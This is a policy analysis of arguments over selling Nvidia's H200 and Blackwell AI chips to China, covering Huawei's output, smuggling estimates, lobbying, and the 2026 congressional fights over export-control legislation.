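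The research argument fits Nvidia's recent results poorly. The other four start from facts that many opponents of selling more chips accept. Whether those facts justify more sales depends largely on forecasts about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and on how much a few years' lead is worth.

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks computing power in "H100-equivalents", found by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. An H200 counts as one because it calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

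### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Developers who buy Nvidia's chips learn to use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. Switching to another company's chips means rewriting code and finding new bugs, so many developers stay with Nvidia. They also push its chips to their limits, which exposes problems that Nvidia can fix in the next generation.

Supporters of sales would rather have Chinese developers do this for Nvidia than for Huawei. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the US is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Lutnick meant much the same when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted".

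Export controls could plausibly help Huawei improve its software by pushing more of Chinese developers' work onto its Ascend chips. Because chips are scarce, those developers also have a strong reason to make the most of the ones they have. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain years behind Nvidia, but thinks Chinese developers could do for Huawei's software what American developers did for Nvidia's CUDA.

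There is good evidence that Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia. When DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, searched developers' documentation for the hardware they had used and found only one notable lab, Zhipu AI, that documented training on Ascend. But it could find no hardware disclosed for at least 40 percent of the top models, so it may have missed some use of Ascend.

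This dependence may be weakening. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages and that Huawei did not specify which one used its chips. Pre-training, the first stage, takes far more computation than the later ones, so doing it on Huawei chips would be much stronger evidence of independence from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running some popular models and beginning to train others.

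Opponents question whether the dependence is worth having. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that America's share of China's chip market is the wrong measure of success. Feith wants American companies to lead worldwide in cloud services, AI models and applications as well as chips. Selling chips to China could make that harder by helping Chinese companies train better models and build data centres in other countries.

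Dependence on US chips would also give the US less leverage than the word "addicted" implies. Chips already in China would keep working if the US stopped sales, so the US would mainly be threatening China's future purchases. Chinese companies that expect such a threat have a reason to keep developing alternatives while they buy US chips.

### Two readings of Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

China's government has discouraged the purchases that, according to the dependence argument, would make China dependent on US chips. In 2025, regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The government later had large companies pause their H200 orders. Feith notes that no H200s had reached China by April 2026, and very few had by July.

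One reading is that Beijing agrees with Sacks about dependence and wants to avoid it. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quotes Xi Jinping telling officials to "persist in being self-reliant" in AI technology. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. If that is right, American licences can't create lasting dependence, because Beijing will allow each chip in only until Huawei can replace it. The Chinese government has reportedly demanded that companies buying H200s also buy Chinese chips, which fits this reading well.

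China may instead have been bargaining. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2025) calls the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them. Within months of the refusal, the US offered the much stronger H200. If so, Chinese companies might buy Nvidia chips in large numbers if the US offered good enough ones, and could come to depend on them. But the US would have to give up more of its lead to create that dependence.

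China's continued restraint after the H200 offer is some evidence against the bargaining explanation, unless Beijing is holding out for Blackwells, which Feith considers possible. He also suggests that Chinese companies may have needed H200s less because they were getting better chips through smuggling, remote access and purchases by their subsidiaries abroad.

On 31 May 2026, BIS said that companies needed a licence to sell Blackwells to Chinese firms in third countries, and in November the Commerce Department restricted remote access. If that last explanation is right and those routes had been keeping demand for H200s low, Chinese companies should now want more H200s. Nvidia's November forecast still assumed no H200 sales to China, but the remote-access rule was then very new.

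The Chinese government and Chinese companies also seem to want different things. By May 2026, exporters had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Chinese developers apparently depend on Nvidia, but their government is trying to end that dependence, and the US can't make it approve imports. This is a serious problem for the dependence argument under either reading.

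### Revenue for American research

Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars, and a company recovers that money by selling as many chips as it can. ITIF (2025) argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association has long made a similar case, and warned in 2023 that overly broad restrictions could make American chipmakers less competitive.

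Nvidia spent $8.7 billion on research and development in its 2024 financial year and $12.9 billion in 2025, according to its annual reports. Chinese customers provided 19 percent of its revenue in 2025. If research spending had fallen in proportion to revenue, losing all of those customers would have cut it by about $2.5 billion, to $10.4 billion. That is a large cut, but the remaining budget would still have been bigger than the previous year's.

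In practice, Nvidia's research budget grew after it lost its H20 sales to China early in its 2026 financial year. It spent about $13.0 billion on research in the first nine months of that year, slightly more than in the whole of the year before. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue fell by 1 percent from the previous quarter, mainly because H20 sales dropped by $4 billion, but it was still 50 percent higher than a year earlier. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s, which it had designed for the Chinese market, to customers outside China.

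An extra $50 billion a year in revenue from China could still pay for more research, adding about $5 billion at Nvidia's 2025 ratio of research spending to revenue. But there is little sign that a lack of cash is holding Nvidia back, since it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 financial year. And while chips are scarce, Nvidia can earn much of the same revenue by selling to other customers.

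The argument is stronger for the American companies that sell chipmaking equipment, which got about a third of their 2025 sales from China. For now it is a weak reason to sell Nvidia's H200, though it could become stronger if demand from American cloud companies fell sharply.

### Whether a ban helps Huawei

Huang told investors in May 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition" would only strengthen them abroad. Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the remark back to him at the December 2026 hearing (Decoding Fox News 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Under a ban, customers who would have preferred Nvidia buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve. A year after his remark to investors, Huang said that Huawei had enjoyed a record year and was "flourishing in our absence", and that China had "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia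 CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*).

Huawei's AI chip business has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026. The consultancy Futurum estimates in *Escape Velocity* that Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025.

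But Huawei started from very little, and its total output of computing power remains far below Nvidia's.

| Estimate | Huawei's output as a share of | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, median assumptions | Nvidia's | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| CFR, high assumptions | Nvidia's | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| IFP, cited by Feith | US production | 1–2% | – |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's | Under 4% | About 1% in 2028, using only Chinese memory |

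These estimates are not fully independent, because forecasters rely on many of the same company roadmaps and leaks. CFR also argues openly for keeping the controls. But small differences in the estimates wouldn't change the conclusion, since even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share in 2026 would reach only 6 percent.

**Huawei can't make more AI chips because it is short of memory.** AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of memory chips. The US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, and estimates that about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM and 750,000 will use a slower type of memory. Most of the rest will depend on foreign HBM that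 Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

The processors are also a problem. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs roughly half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as powerful on paper as Huawei's. CFR had reached almost the same figure a year earlier, based on the two companies' plans.

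Chinese AI companies also describe a shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, according to CFR. Feith cites similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent. These statements are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs, or with a Huawei executive's claim, reported by Geopolitechs, that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American limits. Huang and the executive both had commercial reasons for their claims. The AI companies may exaggerate too, but they gain little by publicly contradicting their government's message of self-reliance.

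**What more Nvidia sales would change.** None of this directly addresses Huang's argument about how a ban affects Huawei. A ban will probably have little effect on Huawei for the next year or two, because memory and manufacturing limit its output and it can sell nearly everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Letting Nvidia sell H200s would give Chinese developers more computing power without reducing Huawei's production much.

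Lost customers would matter more over a longer period. Huawei and its suppliers are deciding now how many factories to build for 2029, and a protected market makes those investments safer. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip limits. That is good evidence that China would pursue its own chips anyway, but the controls may still add to that effort. Chip limits, equipment limits and Chinese subsidies all grew during the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

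Forecasters disagree about how soon China will catch up. Futurum expects it to do so in AI processors in 2027 or 2028 and in the most advanced memory in 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030. It estimates that even if China's memory production grew eighteenfold by the end of the decade, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But that would be at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026, so China could remain far behind Nvidia and still have enough chips for many military and commercial purposes.

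Huawei may also be more competitive on price than on performance. Epoch AI assumes that the stronger version of the Ascend 950 will cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, an improved Blackwell, $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, but the two are equal in memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for inference. Huang's worry about Huawei's exports is therefore reasonable for inference, though Huawei has few chips to export while China itself is short of them.

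The evidence on Huawei supports limits on chipmaking equipment and memory more directly than limits on finished chips, because Huawei lacks equipment and memory. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* makes a modest case even for limits on equipment and memory, concluding that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Opponents of H200 sales need a separate argument about what the chips themselves would add.

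### How much older chips add up to

Huang also told the Senate that America should always have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. H200 sales are compatible with both principles, because the chip is a generation behind Blackwell and the US has far more computing power than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

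Opponents reply that developers can make up for older chips by using more of them, so the number sold matters as much as the generation. Suppose that China received 880,000 H200s in a year, about the number of H200s and comparable AMD chips that BIS had approved for companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. A B200, the standard Blackwell, has 2.27 times the computing power of an H200, so the shipment would equal

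880,000 ÷ 2.27 ≈ 387,000 B200s.

The table compares this with annual output, using Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | B200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000 H200s | 880,000 | 387,000 |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 | 387,000 |
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million | 10.1 million |
| 3 million H200s (a CFR scenario) | 3 million | 1.3 million |

One year of H200 sales at the level BIS has already approved would give China about as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, though the match between the first two rows is a coincidence. The H200s would also work with CUDA, and they would be slightly better for inference because their combined memory bandwidth would be about 10% higher than that of all the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate.

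Khawam's earlier comparison, which put the January 2026 cap at about twice China's expected output, assumed that China would produce less. Feith cites still lower figures from IFP, which put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s. If IFP is right, the H200s would clearly exceed Huawei's output. Counting chips from smaller Chinese designers would somewhat lower the ratio of H200s to Chinese output.

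CFR's scenario of 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. The scenario is far above what the rule now allows, as CFR published it a week after Trump announced the sales and a month before BIS set the cap. It still suggests what lifting the cap would mean, since exporters asked for more than 3 million chips.

The same table also supports Huang's argument. Sales of 880,000 H200s would equal less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, so the US could allow them and remain far ahead. That may reassure people who care about the size of America's lead, but those who worry about what China can do in absolute terms will pay more attention to the doubling of its annual supply.

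Older chips need more space and electricity to do the same work, but CFR judges that China equals or surpasses the US in electricity generation, so electricity is less of a problem for China than for many countries. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* asks why a country that is winning the race would give its main rival what it needs to catch up. Supporters of sales would answer that 4 percent isn't enough to catch up. Neither side can show how large a difference in computing power would produce a decisive military or economic advantage.

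So far, the example describes what the policy permits, not what has happened. If Beijing keeps limiting purchases, H200 sales will do little harm, but they will also bring Nvidia little revenue and create little dependence.

### Chips that reach China anyway

At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. In his written statement, he argued that industry and government should work together because no company could stop smuggling alone.

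Supporters of sales can also argue that if China gets the chips anyway, a ban gives the profit to smugglers and leaves the US with no say over who uses the chips. Licensed sales at least go to known buyers, with conditions and a payment to the Treasury.

**How much smuggling there is.** In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It calculated the figure in two ways:

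- It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The result was about 530,000.
- It multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, then allowed for buyers who bypass the market. The result was about 700,000.

The combined estimate has a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the undetected cases. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

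Other estimates are similar, though partly because the researchers borrowed from one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, but warned that the sellers' stock figures were probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the CNAS estimate and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

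Trade records are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as differences in how the two countries classify goods.

Chips are clearly being smuggled into China despite the controls, but the controls also seem to raise their price. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Chinese buyers therefore get fewer chips for their money, and they go without reliable support.

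High prices for smuggled Nvidia chips also undermine the arguments that Huawei's chips are good substitutes and that China has all the chips it needs. If either were true, few Chinese companies would pay double and risk losing a shipment. Feith treats smuggling as a sign that the controls are working. That goes too far, since a policy that worked perfectly would have no smuggling, but the high prices do show that the controls make chips scarce.

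Whether licensed sales would replace smuggling is uncertain. When the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips apparently fell, which supports the case for selling. But about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a buyer who wants a Blackwell may not accept an H200. Legal H200 sales could therefore mostly add to the supply of smuggled chips rather than replace it.

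Better enforcement is the obvious alternative to selling more chips. In the largest smuggling case so far, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The checks in the Chip Security Act might have caught at least some of those shipments earlier. Huang told senators that Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. If Fleet Intelligence works, the claim that chips will reach China anyway becomes a weaker reason to sell them.

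**Rented chips.** Much less is known about the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is so wide because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. The low estimate would roughly equal all the chips smuggled through 2025, while the high one would far exceed all the computing power China has at home.

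Most of this renting was legal before November 2026, so it is weak evidence about whether controls can be enforced. Wanting Chinese developers to rely on American technology is a better reason to rent them chips than to sell them, because a cloud company can watch for suspicious use and end a customer's access, whereas Nvidia can't take back an H200 from a data centre in Beijing. Feith objects that the strategic benefit of rented chips still goes mostly to China, and a cloud company can't always tell what a customer is using them for.

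### Which disagreements better data could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that companies or the government already know. Cloud companies know how many chips their Chinese customers rent, and the Commerce Department knows how many H200s exporters have reported shipping. If the department required cloud companies to report their Chinese customers' use and published the totals, the range of estimates for rented chips would narrow considerably. Smuggling will remain harder to measure, although location checks on new chips would help.

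The dispute over Huawei is mostly about forecasts, some of which will be easy to check. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. If Huawei produces several times that many without large-scale smuggling, Futurum's view of Chinese chipmaking will seem much more plausible. The same goes for the argument that controls give Huawei a protected market to grow in, though higher output alone wouldn't show that the controls had caused it.

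Two people could agree on how many chips Huawei makes and how many China smuggles, and still disagree about whether the US should sell China the H200. That decision depends on how much risk to accept in return for revenue, influence or better relations with Beijing. According to SemiAnalysis, Lutnick, for example, has said that the US had to resume chip sales to restart China's shipments of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

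## Three decisions in which broad support met lobbying

Nvidia won two of the three biggest decisions about selling AI chips to China between December 2025 and December 2026, when Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of its annual defence bill and Trump approved sales of the H200. Nvidia is likely to lose at least part of the third, because the defence bill for 2027 would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Throughout this period, polls found majority support for limits and Nvidia lobbied against new ones, so neither public opinion nor lobbying alone can explain why the results differed.

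### The defeat of the GAIN AI Act

One well-placed opponent can keep a measure that most members like out of the defence bill without anyone having to vote against it. The House and Senate each prepare a version of the bill. Senior members and party leaders then negotiate a single text, and each chamber votes on it as a whole, usually in December. If a provision falls in another committee's area, as export controls do, the negotiators normally seek the approval of that committee's leaders.

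In September 2025, legislation on AI chips faced steep odds, and the GAIN AI Act was the one bill that could move that year, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Trump had allowed H20 sales again in July. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, opposed that decision and had asked Howard Lutnick to consider a different approach. Axios singled him out as a critic who was still trying to influence the White House in public.

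In October the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. The House's version had nothing similar, so the negotiators had to decide whether to keep the provision. Nvidia led the effort to remove it, with White House backing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In early December Jensen Huang met Trump and then a group of Republican senators. Over the weekend of 6 and 7 December, the negotiators agreed on a text that left out the act.

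The timing suggests that Nvidia and the White House got the act removed, but no public record shows which negotiators wanted it out or why. Negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has passed, so the act might have failed even if Huang had not gone to Washington.

Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025) describes two measures against China that the negotiators kept, so a general reluctance to confront China can't explain why they left out the GAIN AI Act. The Biosecure Act would block some Chinese biotechnology companies from government-funded contracts, and the FIGHT China Act would authorise the administration to bar American investment in Chinese AI and advanced computing. Neither would take sales away from a large American exporter, and the FIGHT China Act would leave the decision to the administration. The GAIN AI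 Act, by contrast, would have cost Nvidia sales and forced BIS to refuse licences.

Voters had little chance to notice this. Nvidia and Microsoft had argued about the act in public, but the negotiators decided in private. No member of Congress had to defend a vote against the one limit under discussion, although 65 percent of adults supported strict limits on chip sales in the Reagan Institute's survey that autumn.

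The office of Sen. Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said in July 2026 that the act's "core principles" had gone into the administration's H200 rule. This is partly true, since the rule caps shipments of a chip to China at half of its American sales. But the administration can change its rule at any time, while the act would have put American buyers first by statute.

### The H200 decision

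Trump announced the H200 sales on 8 December 2025, just after the negotiators finished the defence bill. He needed no vote in Congress.

The decision fitted a wider change in his policy towards China. Manila Bulletin's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* (2025) reports that the White House published a national security strategy two days before the defence bill was released. In it, the White House dropped Biden-era language about China as a strategic threat and said the US would "rebalance America's economic relationship with China". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, said the bill's approach stood in "stark contrast" to the White House's recent actions.

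If Trump already wanted better economic relations with Beijing, Nvidia may have influenced the terms of the sales more than the decision to allow them. The evidence about Nvidia's access mostly concerns those terms. Huang bargained with Trump over the government's share of the proceeds, and Nvidia's general counsel helped draft conditions for Chinese buyers. It's harder to say whether Trump would have offered China the H200, rather than a weaker chip, without Huang's advice.

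Members of Congress had much less access to the decision. A month after the announcement, Axios asked the Commerce Department and the White House what the licences' security requirements would be, and neither responded (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, Axios, 2026). BIS set out the requirements the following week, when it published the rule.

Critics in both parties had responded quickly, mainly with bills. In early December, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China for 30 months, according to The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026). Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House after Trump's announcement. Lawmakers also wanted a larger budget for BIS.

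None of this stopped the sales. Mast's committee approved his bill on 21 January, about a week after BIS published its rule. According to the Star, Trump would probably veto the bill if Congress passed it. In April the committee approved more export control bills, but Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) still described the administration as holding back on significant new limits. By May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties.

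A coordinated media campaign against Mast's bill may have helped it in committee. *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* cites one unnamed source who thought the campaign had improved the bill's chances, though supporters of a bill have a reason to claim that attacks on it have backfired. Even if the claim is true, the extra support did not change the policy on the H200.

Congressional criticism might have influenced the conditions BIS attached. The cap on shipments appeared in the January rule, five weeks after the announcement. It may have had a large effect, because exporters asked to sell about four times as many chips as BIS had approved by May. But Commerce officials could have added the cap for their own reasons, such as protecting American buyers from a shortage, and there is no good evidence about who asked for it.

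### Why the chip bills stalled in 2026

Supporters of tighter limits were optimistic by mid-2026. In June, Feith told the Senate Banking Committee that it had a "rare legislative opportunity" to pass a package of export control bills. In July, senators included the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts in a package of amendments to their defence bill. The Chinese government condemned the move within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

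Disputes unrelated to chips then held up the defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked debate because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version, but House Republicans had arranged to attach it to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification requirements for voters (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for that act, and Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent it to him.

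The chip measures also had opponents. A news report posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office in July described significant opposition to all three bills in the technology industry and said the administration had not publicly stated its views on them. In the autumn, Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and the Commerce Department to get the provisions removed or softened.

It is hard to tell whether that lobbying was working, since the bill was barely moving anyway. A final text in December 2026 doesn't show that November's scandal sped anything up, because negotiators had also finished the previous year's defence bill in December.

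### The Megaspeed affair and the hearings

The scandal concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. It mattered for export policy because the US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips and Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang has acknowledged the relationship but denies sharing sensitive information.

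Senior officials knew about the suspicions long before the public did. Caputo and Curi report that a highly classified memo about the relationship reached Trump and other officials in May 2026. At a later meeting, Scott Bessent, Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, pressed Lutnick and his deputy Jeffrey Kessler to act against suspected diversion. Trump approved action in May and again in August, but the Commerce Department did not carry it out.

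The scandal had broken by the time Lutnick met Bessent and other senior officials in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. Lutnick appeared to agree to the restrictions, then said under his breath, "I need to check with the president." According to Caputo and Curi's sources, Lutnick had previously met Trump privately and tried to change his mind. But that afternoon, his colleagues went with him to the Oval Office. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions, and then told the group to go ahead. Lutnick proposed to develop some options and come back. The Commerce Department denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the Situation Room.

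Over the next month, events moved much faster than they had since May:

- By 12 November: Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he favoured limiting China's access to the chips and saw a "developing consensus" in Congress, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).
- Mid-November: The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
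- 23 November: The department blacklisted Megaspeed.
- Late November: Huang returned to his job after Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that the department had by then restricted seven Asian companies, and that lawmakers of both parties wanted tighter limits.
- 3 December: Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, cleared the three chip bills for the defence bill.

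Lutnick was under unusual pressure during these weeks. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether he should leave his post. Lawmakers were criticising him because the administration had refused to blacklist dozens of Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected the US government to tighten the rules.

Some conservatives still opposed the chip provisions at the height of the scandal. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued on 17 November in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for passing the defence bill without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry.

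House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and needed only Scott's approval, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

At the hearing, senators asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. The Business Times reports that his testimony increased support for stricter controls and pushed lawmakers to back the package. But it also reports that Scott signed off before the hearing began, so Huang's testimony could not have changed Scott's decision. The previous month's revelations might have influenced him, as might the prospect of chairing a televised hearing about Nvidia while he was the last obstacle to a bill the company opposed.

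Legal proceedings are adding to the pressure. The Business Times describes a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

### What the December text would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages. Its chip measures would make four main changes, according to The Business Times and Shepardson and Freifeld:

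- The AI OVERWATCH provisions would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. They would also give Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security provisions would require businesses to track their chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The MATCH provisions would press allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire says they are softer than the original bill but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now export to China.
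- The Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips, McGuire says.

The fourth change goes further than the Remote Access Security Act, which would have left the decision to the department. The department's November rule already restricts remote access, so the new provision would mainly stop a later administration from simply withdrawing the rule.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed several times on its way into the defence bill.

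| Version | Strongest chips, including Blackwell | Chips such as the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, January 2026 | Banned for at least two years | Congress has 30 days to review a licence and may try to block it |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | BIS refuses every application | BIS gives Congress 30 days' notice and several certifications |
| Senate defence bill, July 2026 | Banned for 18 months | Commerce certifies sales to Congress and gives no blanket approvals |
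| Negotiated defence bill, December 2026 | Banned for at least 18 months | Congress gains power over exports |

The two-year figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026), which describes the ban as putting existing controls into law.

The cut from two years to 18 months matters because it would give Trump more time in office after the ban ends. If he signed the bill in late December 2026, an 18-month ban could end in late June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. A two-year ban would have left him about a month. Nvidia planned to begin shipping Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in 2026, so Blackwell should be at least one generation behind by mid-2028. Trump approved the H200 when it was one generation behind.

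The bill became stricter in other ways during 2026. In January, Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described the House bill as leaving the H20 below its limits. The U.S. Senate bill in April added a memory-speed threshold that would cover the H20. Mast's June amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published, used the same threshold and barred BIS from changing the technical definitions until two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

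The April Senate bill would have made H200 sales difficult without banning them. Before approving a licence, BIS would have had to certify both that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips or high-bandwidth memory for Americans and that it would not harm America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Congress would have received the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of the sale's effect on American leadership in AI, including any alternative view from the director of national intelligence. The requirements would also have covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

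Two clauses in the April bill would affect Nvidia sooner than the Blackwell ban would, if the final act includes them. One would cancel existing licences, so exporters would have to reapply for any of the nearly 880,000 approved chips they had not yet shipped. The other would make BIS refuse all applications, including those for the H200, until two weeks after the administration submits its AI strategy. The administration could therefore shorten the pause by writing the strategy quickly. The July summary from Banks's office lists the strategy, the certifications and the bar on blanket approvals, but does not mention the cancellation or the pause.

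The same defence bill contains a much longer restriction that large companies wanted. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the US until at least 2042, and that General Motors and Toyota were among the carmakers that lobbied for it. The difference in length is weak evidence that restrictions last longer when industry supports them. A Biden-era regulation already keeps most Chinese carmakers out, and chips go out of date much faster than cars, so a 15-year ban on Blackwells would add little after the first few years.

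As of 9 December 2026, the House could vote on the bill within days, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it. The Senate and Trump would still have to act. Trump promised in the summer to sign nothing before the SAVE America Act, which could be an obstacle because none of the bill's nine divisions bears that act's name. It is unclear whether he still means to keep the promise. Huang was due to testify again in a closed session of the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December.

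### Publicity or the president's position

| | GAIN AI Act | H200 sales | 2027 defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Congressional negotiators | Trump, then BIS | Congressional leaders and committee chairs, with final votes to come |
| Nvidia's access | Huang met Trump and Republican senators | Huang bargained with Trump, and Nvidia helped draft conditions | Nvidia lobbied the administration, but Huang also faced hostile questions in Congress |
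| Visibility | Low outside Washington | High in Washington | Very high from November |
| White House position | Against the act | For the sales | No public position by July, and the Blackwell ban matches existing policy |
| Result | Left out | Approved with conditions | Chip limits included, but not yet law |

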